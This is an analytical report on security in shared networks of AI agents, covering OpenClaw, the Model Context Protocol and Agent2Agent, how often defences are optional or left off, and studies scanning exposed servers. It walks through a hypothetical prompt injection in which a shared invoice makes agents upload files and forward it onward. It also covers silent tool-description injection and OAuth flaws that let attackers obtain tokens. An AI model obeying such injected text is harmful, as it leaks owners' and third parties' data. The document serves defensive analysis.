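# Mandatory and optional security defences in shared networks of AI agents, and the harm an unprotected agent does to others

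## What a shared agent network is, and what makes a defence optional or mandatory

A shared agent network consists of AI agents that belong to different owners and affect one another through shared protocols, tool servers, add-on marketplaces or message channels. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools such as a shell (a computer's command line), an email account or a web browser. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report commissioned by the Australian government, defines an agent by a repeating loop in which the model plans a step, acts, observes the outcome and plans again. A model that answers one question and stops is not an agent in this sense.

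Defences for these networks include passwords, permission checks and isolated environments for risky commands. Many are optional, meaning that each developer or owner decides whether to use them. That decision affects people who had no say in it, because an attacker who takes over one agent can use it to attack the others. This is why people disagree about which defences should stay optional and which should be mandatory for everyone who joins a network.

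*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) defines a network as two or more autonomous agents that interact, either directly or by changing an environment they share. Two assistants that edit the same calendar therefore form a network, even if they never exchange messages. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of such systems, also defines a network by interaction. Agents that all run on the same model form a network if their outputs affect one another, but a single agent that calls five models in turn does not.

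Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, and as of mid-2026 they had yet to see an organisation deliberately connect agents across several business functions. Agents inside a firm interact mostly by accident, in shared documents and codebases. Consumers can deploy agents more freely because they need no approval from a risk department, and their agents have begun to appear as "users" of companies' customer services.

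### One agent and its connections

OpenClaw is a consumer agent of this kind. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published it as free and open-source software in November 2025, under another name. It runs on the owner's own machine and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Discord. According to TechRadar's *How to safely experiment with OpenClaw*, it can browse the web, manage files, run scripts and work on a schedule while the owner is away. Its gateway, a process that runs all the time, connects the chat apps to the model and the tools.

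Suppose Marta, a freelance bookkeeper, runs an OpenClaw agent on her work laptop. The agent reads a WhatsApp group she shares with six clients, several of whom run agents of their own. She has also installed a skill, an add-on package of instructions and code, for reading receipts. OpenClaw users can write their own skills or get them from other people, for example through ClawHub, the project's public marketplace, which Infosecurity Magazine's *What CISOs Should Know (And Do) About OpenClaw* describes. Installing someone else's skill is close to running a stranger's program. OpenClaw's *Security* guidance, as of July 2026, advises users to treat skill folders as trusted code and restrict who can modify them.

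One of Marta's clients, an importing firm, runs a tool server that lets agents search and file its invoices. A tool server is a service that offers tools to agents, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for finding and calling external tools and data sources. Developers can implement MCP with a software development kit (SDK), a package of ready-made code. In July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion downloads a month across its main SDKs. MCP is clearly in wide use, though the number of people or servers behind those downloads is far smaller, because automated builds download the same package many times.

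Every participant in such a network is a node, including Marta's agent, her clients' agents, the firm's tool server, and platforms such as ClawHub and WhatsApp. Yang and colleagues use a narrower unit, the "principal", and treat routers, data stores and other shared components as infrastructure. The wider term is more useful for discussing missing defences, because a tool server can lack a password just as an agent can lack a sandbox.

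Reid and colleagues sort deployments by what common authority, if any, governs the agents. A company can impose a rule on every agent it runs. Several companies on one platform can agree on rules that bind them all. Open infrastructure has no central authority, and a link to an unknown agent may not be governed at all. Marta's network is mostly open, though WhatsApp, ClawHub and the importing firm each control parts of it. Nobody governs the whole network, so it is not obvious who could make a defence compulsory for all of it.

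### Injection, authentication, authorization and sandboxing

In a prompt injection, an attacker places text in something an agent will read, and the agent follows it as an instruction. *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks* (Xu and Chen, 2026) traces the weakness to how agent software joins trusted instructions and outside material into one text, in which the model often can't reliably tell commands from data. The attacker's text can reach Marta's agent in a chat message, a web page, an attachment, or a tool server's response.

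Limiting who may address the agent does not close these routes. Under OpenClaw's default settings in July 2026, the model received quoted messages and earlier parts of a thread even when their authors were not allowed to give the agent orders.

Authentication checks who a caller is, and authorization determines what that caller may do. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) uses a different error code for each. A caller without a valid token, a kind of digital pass, gets code 401, and a caller whose token is valid but too limited gets code 403. If the firm gave Marta's agent a token only for reading files, the agent could search the invoices but would get a 403 if it tried to change one. Authentication can also bring full authorization, as in an OpenClaw gateway, where anyone with the shared token or password for the web interface has all the owner's powers.

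A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, commands and network addresses an agent can reach, even after an injection has hijacked it. It does not stop the injection itself. When OpenClaw's sandbox is on, the agent's tools can reach only a separate working folder unless the owner allows more. Without the sandbox, they run directly on the owner's machine, according to OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*.

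### Four grades of a defence

An opt-in defence stays off until a developer or operator switches it on. An on-by-default defence works from installation, but the operator can switch it off. A defence is required on paper if a specification or policy requires it but nobody checks that nodes comply. A defence is enforced if a node cannot run or take part in the network without it.

A password on the importing firm's tool server, for example, can use the same technology at every grade from optional to mandatory, but the grades differ in who has to act.

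| Grade | The password on the tool server | Who must act for it to work | Who must act for it to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | The software has a password setting, off at installation | The operator, who has to know about the setting and use it | Nobody |
| On by default | Installation generates a password, and the server turns away callers without it | Nobody, once the developer has shipped it | The operator, by switching it off |
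| Required on paper | The specification demands a password, and nobody checks | The developer who builds it in and the operator who keeps it on | Nobody; neglect by either is enough |
| Enforced | The server will not start without a password, or other nodes refuse to deal with it | Whoever builds and maintains the check | Someone who evades or breaks the check, or a gatekeeper who grants an exception |

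The grades are not a simple ranking from weak to strong. A default can protect better than a written rule, even though the rule sounds stricter, because an operator can break the rule through neglect but has to take a deliberate step to remove the default. A network where every server ships with a password, but no rule requires one, could easily be better protected than a network with a rule and no default.

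OpenClaw's settings of July 2026 fell under two of the grades. Sandboxing was opt-in. Gateway authentication was on by default. The set-up procedure generated a token, and a gateway with no valid authentication method refused connections. According to the same guidance, operators could still disable the harder controls, including the sandbox and channel allowlists, "by design".

Users may turn off a default defence just to get software running. A quick-start guide from E2B, a company that hosts sandboxes, has the user set insecure flags on OpenClaw's control interface to get it working. E2B recommends a later step, after testing, that turns the flags off and restores device authentication. The access token stays in force throughout, so the interface is never completely unprotected. But a user who stops reading once the interface works keeps the weaker setting without having decided to.

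The MCP specification contains both optional and mandatory defences. Authorization is optional, but under the specification a server that supports it must follow certain rules, such as accepting only tokens meant for that server. These rules apply only to servers that support authorization, so a server with no access control at all breaks none of them.

Enforcement is rarer, and how hard it is to get around depends largely on where the check runs. In OpenClaw, people other than the owner cannot use the agent's scheduling and gateway-control tools through chat, whatever the configuration. This check runs inside the software, which is open source, so an owner can remove it by editing the code. A refusal by other nodes is harder to get around, because Marta cannot edit the importing firm's server.

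The same defence can also have different grades for different parties. Under MCP, a password on the firm's server is opt-in for the firm. Once the firm switches it on, it is enforced against Marta's agent, which gets a 401 until it presents a valid token. People arguing about whether a protection is "mandatory" can misunderstand each other if one side means mandatory for the node that installs it and the other means mandatory for the nodes that have to satisfy it.

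### Whether a defence exists, whether it is on, and whether others can rely on it

OpenClaw's sandbox shows why these questions, which are often confused, should be kept separate. The documentation confirms that OpenClaw has a sandbox, but whether Marta uses it depends on a setting in a configuration file on her laptop. Her clients cannot read that file, and her agent's WhatsApp messages don't show how she set it.

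A password is easier to check from outside. Anyone can test the firm's tool server by calling it without a token, and a 401 reply is good evidence that some check is running at that moment. It is not evidence that the server also rejects tokens meant for a different server, as the MCP rules require. The firm learns little about the agents that call its server. Since the July 2026 version of the protocol, each request includes the caller's identity and capabilities, but the caller's own software fills in those fields, and a name and version number don't show whether an agent runs in a sandbox.

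This matters because people adjust their own precautions to what they can count on. If the firm knew that every agent calling its server was sandboxed and that no attachment could turn one against it, it might let agents file invoices without a person's approval. Because it doesn't know this, it has to plan for the worst caller or accept the risk.

A defence's coverage is the share of nodes that have it switched on. This figure helps someone planning for the whole network, but it doesn't help the firm decide about Marta, who may be one of the exceptions. In an open network, coverage also changes whenever nodes join or leave. Yang and colleagues raise the same difficulty with claims that a system can tolerate a fixed fraction of malicious members, because without rules on admission and identity it is unclear who counts as a member. Enforcing the defence at the point of entry would spare the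 firm from guessing, provided the check tests for the right thing and works.

Some threats would remain even if every agent were protected. Schroeder de Witt argues that some dangers, such as secret collusion, arise from interaction between agents and cannot be addressed by securing agents one at a time. A mandatory password or sandbox secures each agent separately, so it has this limit however well the network enforces it.

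### Who bears the loss

An externality is a harm that one party's choice causes to others and that the party does not bear. Suppose Marta leaves the sandbox off and lets her agent send messages without asking her. Someone posts a supplier's invoice in the group chat, and the file contains hidden instructions for any agent that opens it to upload whatever documents it can find and then forward the file to its owner's contacts. Marta's agent opens the file and follows the instructions.

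Her clients' agents now receive the invoice from Marta's account. By default, OpenClaw ignores direct messages from unknown senders until the owner approves them, but her clients approved Marta long ago. The message also passes authentication because it does come from her account. Some of the agents open the file and upload their owners' documents in turn. Marta's agent also holds a valid token for the importing firm's tool server, so it can fetch the firm's invoices and pass every check.

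Marta loses some files, a private loss that she can weigh against the trouble of setting up a sandbox. Her clients lose files too, partly because of her settings. Their losses are the externality, because she leaves them out of her decision unless she chooses to care about them. She may bear some of the harm herself if clients leave or sue, but for that somebody has to trace the leak to her laptop. Reid and colleagues point out that in a chain of agents, investigators may have to reconstruct the sequence of actions after the fact.

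Defences also differ in whom they protect. A sandbox would have kept most of Marta's files out of reach, which gives her a selfish reason to install one, but it would have protected her clients much less. OpenClaw's sample settings for a public-facing agent put every session in a sandbox and remove access to files and the shell, but leave the Discord, Slack, Telegram and WhatsApp tools available. An attacker who hijacks an agent with those settings finds few of the owner's documents to steal and can still write to people who trust the owner. A limit on outgoing messages would have protected Marta's clients better, but she would have borne the inconvenience.

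## How optional rules in a protocol become missing protections

The importing firm can switch on a protection only if its software includes it, which depends on two groups outside the firm. The protocol's designers decide what to require of a tool server, and the SDK developers decide how much of that to build. Either group can leave out a protection before the operator has any settings to choose.

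### MUST, SHOULD and MAY

MCP shows how binding each rule is with capitalised keywords that many internet standards share. Model Context Protocol (2024) takes their meanings from RFC 2119 (1997). MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD marks a recommendation, which a developer may set aside for a good reason after weighing the consequences. MAY marks an optional feature. The keywords determine only whether software conforms to the specification, and software that breaks a MUST often still works.

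Many MUST rules also apply only under certain conditions. For example, some of MCP's rules apply only to servers that support authorization. A developer who finds such a rule burdensome can avoid it by leaving out the feature that triggers it.

*Compatibility at a Cost* (Yang, Bai and Lu, 2026), a University of Minnesota study, sorts the 275 rules in MCP's June 2025 revision into 59 unconditional requirements, 78 MUST rules with a condition, and 138 rules weaker than MUST. Only about a fifth of the rules therefore bind every implementation.

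### One notice, from the specification to the client

One of the 138 weaker rules concerns changes to a server's tools. An MCP client, the part of an agent's software that talks to tool servers, fetches a list of tools and their descriptions, which the model reads to decide which tool to use. When the list changes, "servers that declared the listChanged capability SHOULD send a notification". The rule matters for security because anyone who can rewrite a description can plant a prompt injection in it.

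Yang, Bai and Lu examined how two SDKs implement the rule. In the TypeScript SDK, the code that updates a tool also sends the notice, so server developers get it automatically. The Python SDK had a function for sending the notice, but the function that adds a tool never called it. Developers who wanted the notice had to know about the rule and write the call themselves.

Suppose the importing firm built its server with the Python SDK, and an intruder rewrites the description of its invoice search. If a notice reaches the client on Marta's laptop, the notice shows only that the list has changed. To find out what changed, the client has to fetch the list again and compare the new descriptions with the ones Marta approved. It then has to prompt her to review any difference. A client can receive the notice and do none of this. Without the notice, the client has no signal of the change, and the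 next time it fetches the list, the new description enters the model's context with nothing to mark it as new.

Yang, Bai and Lu call this a silent prompt injection and treat the missing notice as a missing guardrail, which overstates what the notice can do. They assume a malicious or compromised server, and the server itself sends the notice. An attacker who controls the server's code can leave the notice out, whichever SDK the firm chose and whether the keyword is SHOULD or MUST. The notice helps if the attacker can alter a description but not the code, or if an honest operator makes a change that users ought to know about. Against a dishonest server, the client needs its own check, such as storing a fingerprint of each approved description and comparing it with the description it receives at every fetch. MCP's security team acknowledged the report in mild terms: "We agree that servers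 should declare this as a best practice."

Some clients may not act on the notice. In *MCP*, a thread on the Cursor code editor's forum, a user described a test server that sent the notice and added a second tool. The tool stayed unavailable until the session restarted, and the user reported the same behaviour in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. This is one person's report, and the complaint was about inconvenience, but a client that ignores the notice presumably doesn't warn users about changed descriptions either.

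Since July 2026 the notice has depended on the client's choice as well as the server's. Model Context Protocol (2026) requires a client to open a subscription and list the kinds of change it should be told about, and the server MUST NOT send notices of any other kind. The server must still declare the capability, as Model Context Protocol's *Notification Subscriptions* explains for the Ruby SDK. The SDKs for different languages also still differ in how much they leave to the developer. In the TypeScript SDK, registering a tool declares the capability automatically, and most servers never send the notice by hand, according to Model Context Protocol's version 2 documentation. In Python, the developer must write a line of code that publishes the change, according to Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions*.

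The July revision also added a partial substitute. According to the change list in Model Context Protocol (2026), every tool list must now carry a freshness period, a suggested limit on how long the client keeps its copy. A client that fetches the list again when the period ends will get the new descriptions even if it received no notice. But the client still has to compare them with the old ones, and the server chooses the length of the period.

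### What ten SDKs left out

Yang, Bai and Lu built a tool to check all 275 rules in all ten official SDKs. It relies on the fact that most MCP rules have the form "under this condition, do this". The tool reduces each SDK, whatever its programming language, to a list of its functions and the conditions under which the code calls them. For each rule, a language model proposes search words, reads the matching code, and judges whether the required action happens under the right condition. If its confidence is low, it tries new search words, and as a last resort it searches the whole codebase. The 2,750 checks cost $542, or about 20 cents each.

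The tool flagged 1,270 rules as unimplemented, 46% of the checks. Human reviewers examined 20 flagged and 20 unflagged rules from each SDK. They agreed with 86% of the flags and found that 13.5% of the unflagged rules were also missing. These two kinds of error offset each other, so the total is probably about right, but roughly one entry in seven is wrong. The tool did worst on the Python SDK, where only 65% of the sampled flags were correct and from which most of the paper's examples come.

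Yang, Bai and Lu conclude that SDK developers tend to follow the mandatory rules and often skip the optional ones. Their figures don't support this. Conditional and weaker rules make up 78% of the missing rules, but they also make up 78% of all the rules. The table compares the rates for five of the SDKs and for all ten together. (For the last cell the paper prints a total of 1,015, but its own rows add up to 995.)

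| SDK | Unconditional MUST rules flagged as missing | All other rules flagged as missing |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 18 of 59 (31%) | 62 of 216 (29%) |
| TypeScript | 20 of 59 (34%) | 62 of 216 (29%) |
| Python | 17 of 59 (29%) | 76 of 216 (35%) |
| Kotlin | 36 of 59 (61%) | 111 of 216 (51%) |
| PHP | 42 of 59 (71%) | 169 of 216 (78%) |
| All ten | 275 of 590 (47%) | 995 of 2,160 (46%) |

The choice of SDK mattered far more than the keyword. The small differences between the columns mean little, because the tool may make more mistakes on some kinds of rule than on others. But if the word MUST strongly affected what developers build, the effect would probably show up here, and it doesn't. An unconditional MUST that nobody checks is optional in practice, and the SDK developers seem to have given it no more priority than other rules.

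These counts describe SDK code from 2025, and MCP has been revised twice since. They don't cover running servers, where the importing firm's developers can add a missing check themselves if they know it's missing.

The study's headline figure of 1,265 "potential risks" comes from a filter meant to separate dangerous gaps from harmless ones. The filter classes a gap as exploitable if it lets an attacker control what a message contains or when it is sent. Nearly every rule in a messaging protocol governs one or the other, so the filter classed 1,265 of the 1,270 gaps as exploitable.

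The gaps that passed are a mixed group, as two examples show. Under one rule, users SHOULD be able to configure how often the software sends pings, short messages that test whether a connection is alive. The Python SDK had no such setting, and its maintainers gave the problem priority P3. The second gap broke a MUST. The Python client checked that a token existed and had not expired, but not who had issued it, so it could send one server a token meant for another. The maintainers gave this gap priority P0, the most urgent grade.

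The maintainers' response is better evidence than the filter, though it covers few cases. Yang, Bai and Lu submitted 26 reports, and maintainers acknowledged 20: all three sent through MCP's private security channel, 15 of the 20 on the Python SDK, and one each for Go and TypeScript. The maintainers gave five of the Python reports high priority. They marked the five Python reports they had not acknowledged as duplicates of an existing proposal for conformance testing, and invited the researchers to contribute their tool to it.

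Yang, Bai and Lu deliberately left out of the public reports how an attacker might use the gap. Those acknowledgements therefore confirm only that code was missing, not that its absence was dangerous. It is also unclear how well the 26 represent the rest, because the paper describes them in one place as a random sample and in another as a small subset written up by hand.

### Authorization in MCP since 2024

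The first MCP specification, Model Context Protocol (2024), published that November, did not include authentication or authorization in its core. Ways to add them were under consideration, and in the meantime clients and servers could agree on their own methods.

The March 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) added a framework built on OAuth 2.1, a standard that lets a user authorize a program to act on an account without giving it the password. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes OAuth 2.1 as having been the mandatory framework for authentication over HTTP, the protocol of the web, since that revision. But the revision itself (Model Context Protocol, 2025) contains the sentence "Authorization is OPTIONAL for MCP implementations."

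The two statements are compatible because the requirement to use OAuth 2.1 applies only to "MCP auth implementations", meaning software whose developers have already chosen to support authorization. Even then, HTTP implementations SHOULD follow the authorization framework but are not strictly required to. The November 2025 revision, Model Context Protocol (2025), also lets clients and servers negotiate their own methods, so a server that checks a fixed key instead of using OAuth can still conform.

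Authorization is optional in the June 2025 authorization page, Model Context Protocol (2025), but readers can easily mistake it for a requirement. Yang, Bai and Lu quote a rule that servers using HTTP "MUST implement OAuth 2.0", but the page contains no such sentence. The closest rule is that servers MUST implement OAuth 2.0 Protected Resource Metadata, a file that clients use to find where they can get a token. Read alone, this rule seems to apply to every server, but it appears below the statement that authorization is optional.

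Later revisions made authorization stricter for those who use it but kept it optional. In June 2025, Model Context Protocol (2025) began requiring clients to name the server for which they want a token, so that a malicious server can't obtain tokens for other services. It also required servers to reject tokens issued for anyone else. The protocol's November 2025 revision recommended that clients publish a document at a web address to identify themselves to servers they have never dealt with. It downgraded the previous method, automatic client registration, from SHOULD to MAY.

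The newest revision of the Model Context Protocol, dated 28 July 2026, addresses mix-ups between authorization servers, the services that issue tokens. A client must now check the issuer's identity whenever the response includes it, and must not reuse its credentials with a different issuer. Authorization itself is still optional, both in this revision and in the working draft. A server with no login therefore conforms to the authorization rules of all five revisions, and about 40% of the live remote servers that Zhou and colleagues found had no login.

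### Agent2Agent

Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google introduced in April 2025, lets agents delegate tasks to other agents. Each agent publishes an agent card, a machine-readable description of its skills, its address, and the kinds of login it accepts. Under version 0.3 of the specification, from July 2025, a server MUST authenticate every request according to the requirements declared on its card. But declaring requirements is optional, and an agent whose card lists none has nothing to enforce. As in MCP, the MUST therefore depends on a condition that the developer controls.

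Version 0.3 of Agent2Agent also allows an agent's owner to sign the card that describes the agent. A caller with a trustworthy copy of the owner's public key can then detect changes made by anyone who doesn't have the signing key, but the signature doesn't help if the owner writes a misleading description. Signing is optional, so a caller who insisted on it would have to turn away agents that conform to the protocol. MCP's list of changes for July 2026 includes no equivalent for tool descriptions.

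### The case for optional rules

MCP began as a way to connect an application to tools on the same computer, where a login makes little sense. The agent's software starts the tool server and exchanges text with it directly, so there is no network address for a stranger to call. Zhou and colleagues place such a server inside the same trust boundary as the application that launched it. Anyone who can talk to the server can generally already run programs as the user, so a login would stop almost nobody. Under the specification, these local servers SHOULD NOT follow OAuth and should take any credentials from the computer's environment settings.

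A strict standard would also burden software with rules it doesn't need. Yang, Bai and Lu, who criticize MCP's leniency, give the example of an agent with a fixed set of tools. If every rule about tool changes were an unconditional MUST, its developers would have to build a notice that it would never send. Some remote servers, such as one that offers a public timetable, don't need a login either. MCP's official guidance strongly recommends authorization for servers that handle personal data or need a record of who did what, and leaves it optional for others. A protocol that excluded such uses might lose their developers to a less secure competitor.

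These are good arguments for exceptions, but weaker ones for leaving the decision to each developer, because the exceptions could be written into the rule. MCP could require authentication from every server that is reachable over a network and offers anything beyond public data, which would exempt local servers automatically. It could also require the notice from every server that changes its tools. Developers decide whether a server "supports authorization", but outsiders can test whether strangers can reach it over the internet. It is harder to judge from outside whether a server's data are public, and a rule of this kind would produce disputes about that.

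Stricter rules would also make many working servers non-conforming on the day of publication. MCP is avoiding this with its new issuer check by giving developers time to prepare. Authorization servers SHOULD now identify themselves in their responses, and MCP has announced that a future revision will probably change this to a MUST. The authorization pages of the July revision and the working draft contain no such notice for authorization itself.

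Yang, Bai and Lu recommend that MCP's designers set a small baseline by changing the optional rules that most affect security to MUST. This would give users firmer grounds for a bug report. But the researchers' tool also flagged 47% of the existing unconditional requirements as missing from the SDKs, so developers are unlikely to build a check because of a stronger keyword unless someone also tests for it.

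## Default settings and what developers leave switched off

The gaps in MCP's rules and SDKs matter most if running servers share them. Several researchers have tried to find out by contacting servers over the internet. They often get the addresses of likely MCP servers from a search engine for internet-connected machines, such as Shodan or FOFA. A program then sends MCP's opening handshake message to each address and keeps those that answer as an MCP server would. This method misses servers that a stranger can't reach, including local servers on laptops and those inside company networks, so the results describe only public servers, which may well be a minority.

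### Servers that ask for no credentials

Zhou and colleagues collected 28,715 candidate addresses from FOFA and Shodan and confirmed 7,973 of them as live MCP servers. They checked a random 100 by hand and found one false positive. Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55%) had no authentication and 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth. The other 2,312 (29.00%) used a static token or API key, a fixed secret that the caller sends with each request.

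These are shares of addresses, not operators. The researchers removed duplicates only where two candidates had the same IP address and port. When they later inspected 1,118 of the OAuth servers more closely, they threw out 387 as redundant, for example because one deployment ran in several copies. Another 32 advertised a login but didn't need one. The paper reports no such clean-up for the unauthenticated group, so a few operators with many copies could have raised or lowered the 40.55% figure.

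A missing login does little harm on a server with nothing to protect. Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the unauthenticated servers and judged most of them to be tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. But one was a firm's customer database, meant for internal use, where anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. The people in those records had no say in how the firm set up its server. The paper doesn't give the sample size, so readers can't estimate how common such exposures are.

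For *MCP Servers on the Internet*, Censys, a company that maps internet-connected machines, counted 12,520 publicly reachable MCP services on 28 April 2026 and read their tool lists without running any tools. About 90 services listed tools with names like run_command or shell_exec, and 1,056 offered ways to query databases. The count passed 21,000 by 6 May, but Censys had begun scanning only on 24 April, so much of the rise may come from the scanner finding servers that were already online.

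João Cruz of the security firm Bitsight looked for MCP servers by searching for web addresses with "mcp" in the name and for other typical traces. In *Do You Know Which AIs Your MCP Server Is Talking To?*, he reports roughly 1,000 servers that returned their full tool lists with no authorization. One listed tools for deleting parts of a company's computing cluster and running commands inside it. Others were open for good reason, such as those serving public documentation.

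Tool lists can also mislead. One of the most alarming servers in the Censys data was named prod-corp-mcp-server and listed what looked like API keys and production database settings. Censys concluded that it was most likely a honeypot, a decoy meant to attract attackers, or a deliberate test. A scan that doesn't recognise such decoys wrongly counts their operators as careless.

### Why "no OAuth" doesn't mean "no login"

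Padilla's *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that 380 of the 414 servers he audited in July 2026 (91.8%) lacked OAuth. A server without OAuth can still require a static token or an API key, so this is not necessarily the share of servers that were open to anyone, although Padilla at one point calls it the "rate of unauthenticated servers". Only one of his four scans, on 21 July, recorded how many servers required no credential of any kind.

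| | Zhou and colleagues | Padilla |
|---|---|---|
| No OAuth | 5,545 of 7,973 (69.5%) | 380 of 414 (91.8%) |
| No credential of any kind | 3,233 of 7,973 (40.5%) | 106 of 464 (22.8%) |

Padilla thus found less OAuth than Zhou and colleagues, but also fewer completely open servers. The low OAuth figure probably comes from how he chose his sample. His program confirmed a server only if it completed the handshake for a caller without credentials, and it set aside servers that answered with an authentication error. This would have excluded many servers with a working OAuth login. Padilla also states that he tested only servers with no authentication requirement, which is hard to reconcile with the 34 that did have OAuth but would largely explain the 91.8%.

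Padilla's lower share of open servers may reflect a stricter test. He counted a server as open if a caller could use its tools without a credential. Some servers complete the handshake with anyone and require a token only when the caller tries to use a tool. Zhou and colleagues describe a handshake and a check of authentication behaviour, and they avoided running sensitive tools at scale, so their count of 3,233 may include some of these servers. The two studies also searched in different places. Padilla drew on eleven sources, including code repositories and MCP directories.

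Padilla's 22.8% excludes servers that refused his handshake. Including them would lower the figure further, so the two studies disagree by more than the table suggests. Zhou and colleagues have the larger sample, but Padilla's test is more direct. It is still uncertain how many public servers a stranger can use, though both studies find a substantial number.

Padilla also reports 687 tools that gave shell access without a login. This figure needs confirmation before anyone relies on it, because Censys had earlier published the same number for something different, the services it classed as "system control". The match could be a coincidence.

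Padilla scanned repeatedly, and of the 464 servers he confirmed on 21 July, 193 had gone by 24 July. This fits the impression that many public servers are experiments. But only 9 of the 41 servers he rated critical disappeared over the same three days. He suggests that people were using the critical servers for real work, but he didn't establish this.

### Logins that let an attacker in

A server with OAuth can still be insecure. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers and confirmed at least one flaw in each, 325 in total. The most common flaw, on 114 servers, was in client registration, where the login service accepted any return address from anyone registering a program. The service later sends a code to that address as proof that the user approved. These services let new programs register automatically because agents come with many different client programs.

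Suppose the importing firm's server has this flaw. An attacker registers a program with a return address he controls and sends Marta a link. The link takes her to the firm's genuine login service, where she approves the request. The service then sends the code to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token and reads the firm's invoices as Marta.

The researchers also found 81 servers that let callers skip or weaken PKCE, which protects the code in transit. The program that starts a login creates a one-time secret and must present it to collect the token, so a thief who intercepts the code can't use it. PKCE would not have protected Marta, because the attacker's program started the login and knew the secret. A clear approval page might have protected her, but on 72 servers the page didn't show where the code would go.

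"Every server" here means about 5% of the OAuth servers in the study, and these were probably weaker than average. Zhou and colleagues could test only servers that offered automatic registration, which fewer than half did, and they had to exclude 316 servers with strict company access controls. The high rate of registration flaws therefore can't be generalized to all OAuth servers.

There is good evidence that the flaws exist. The researchers verified each one by hand, and their reports led to nine entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. They did not go as far as taking over real accounts. A flawed login is usually still better than none, because the attacker has to trick a user into approving something, while anyone who finds an open server can use it.

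### Two explanations for the exposed OpenClaw gateways

In February 2026 the security vendor SecurityScorecard reported 40,214 OpenClaw instances exposed to the internet, on 28,663 IP addresses. According to Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable*, a search by page title found 24,034 instances, and a later search by favicon, the icon a browser shows for a web page, raised the count to the reported total. A visible icon shows that strangers can reach the page, but not whether they need a password to go further, so the count doesn't support Techzine's description of the instances as "unsecured".

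SecurityScorecard classed 12,812 of the instances as open to attacks that would let an outsider run commands on the machine. Fixes for three published flaws had been available since 29 January, but most instances ran older versions. The United Nations University (UNU) gives a much higher total of 135,000 exposed instances for early 2026, though such counts depend heavily on who scans and when.

SecurityScorecard blamed the exposure of OpenClaw instances on a default setting. It said OpenClaw listened on 0.0.0.0, which means every network connection the machine has, when it should have listened on 127.0.0.1, the loopback address, which only programs on the same machine can reach. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* covers the same research but attributes the exposure to "widespread misconfiguration". Krebs on Security (2026) likewise reported a penetration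 tester's warning about misconfigured interfaces. Misconfiguration would make the exposure the owners' fault, rather than the developers' for choosing a bad default.

OpenClaw's documentation contradicts SecurityScorecard on the default for ordinary computers. A March 2026 copy lists loopback as the default and tells users not to put the web interface on the public internet. A Datawhale tutorial from the same month adds that the gateway won't start on a non-loopback address without authentication. Both copies are later than the scan, so they don't show what older versions did.

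SecurityScorecard's account fits better for containers, the packaged environments people often use to run software on rented servers. According to OpenClaw's *Network exposure*, as of October 2026, a gateway that detects a container listens on all interfaces unless the owner changes the setting. The internet can reach it only if the container's port is also open to the outside. Since 45% of the exposed instances ran on Alibaba Cloud, many may have been containers with open ports, but the published figures don't list containers separately.

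A bug in a neighbouring component had a similar effect. GitLab's *OpenClaw's Chrome extension relay binds publicly due to wildcard treated as loopback* (2026) describes a browser relay that treated 0.0.0.0 as a local address. If the configuration contained that address, the relay could listen for connections from the whole network.

The other explanation for the exposed gateways is that OpenClaw trusted local connections too much. It automatically approves new devices that connect from the same machine. Some owners use a reverse proxy, a program that receives requests from the internet and passes them to the gateway. If the proxy runs on the same machine as the gateway, every visitor can appear to be local. An owner who followed the advice to stay on loopback could therefore admit strangers by adding a proxy to reach the agent from a phone.

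OpenClaw now guards against this. The gateway doesn't treat a connection as local if it carries the markers that proxies normally add. With token or password authentication on, it also rejects ordinary requests from a proxy on the same machine until the owner lists that proxy as trusted. These guards make the explanation plausible, but they don't show how many gateways admitted strangers this way. Both explanations can be true, because the listening address determines who can reach the gateway, and the trust in local connections affects who gets in.

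### OpenClaw's defaults in autumn 2026

OpenClaw 2.0, released at the end of August 2026, checks network access earlier than before. Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (2026) reports that if an installation would expose OpenClaw to a network without authentication, guided set-up now stops it before changing anything on the machine.

The sandbox stayed optional in OpenClaw 2.0 and was off by default, according to a 31 August report in The Register summarised in ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026). TechSpot reported the same. The new local store for passwords and keys is unencrypted, according to ClawBeat.

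| Protection | What happens if the owner chooses nothing | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Listening only to the same machine | Active on ordinary computers, inactive in containers | On by default, except in containers |
| Token or password on a gateway that listens to a network | The gateway refuses to start without one | Enforced by the software |
| Token or password on a local gateway | Set-up generates a token, and the owner can switch authentication off | On by default |
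| Sandbox for the agent's tools | Tools run directly on the machine | Opt-in |

OpenClaw's defaults now make it harder for a stranger to reach the gateway, but none of them would have stopped the supplier's invoice from leading Marta's agent to her files.

Some owners who leave the sandbox off isolate the agent in other ways. In January a Hacker News user, eric-burel, urged people to turn the sandbox on immediately. Another user claimed in reply that people typically run OpenClaw inside an external sandbox, and said he wouldn't trust the built-in one. A third recommended a virtual machine, a simulated computer that keeps the agent away from the real one.

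### Why developers leave protections out

None of these studies interviewed developers or compared groups that worked with different defaults. The scans measure which defences are missing, but the explanations for why they are missing come from individual cases, documentation and guesswork.

The best-documented reason is that people build a server for private use and then put it on a network without reconsidering who can reach it. This happened with the customer database that Zhou and colleagues found. Censys found what looks like another case, a server named mac-bridge that apparently ran on somebody's laptop and advertised a full command line and clipboard access.

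Cruz showed that a single start-up option makes DBHub, a tool server for databases, communicate over HTTP instead of only with a local program. An agent then read out a sample table of employees without logging in. Padilla attributes the general lack of authentication on MCP servers to the protocol's local origins. He says the easiest set-up command produces an open HTTP server, but he didn't compare servers built with that command to others, so his explanation is untested.

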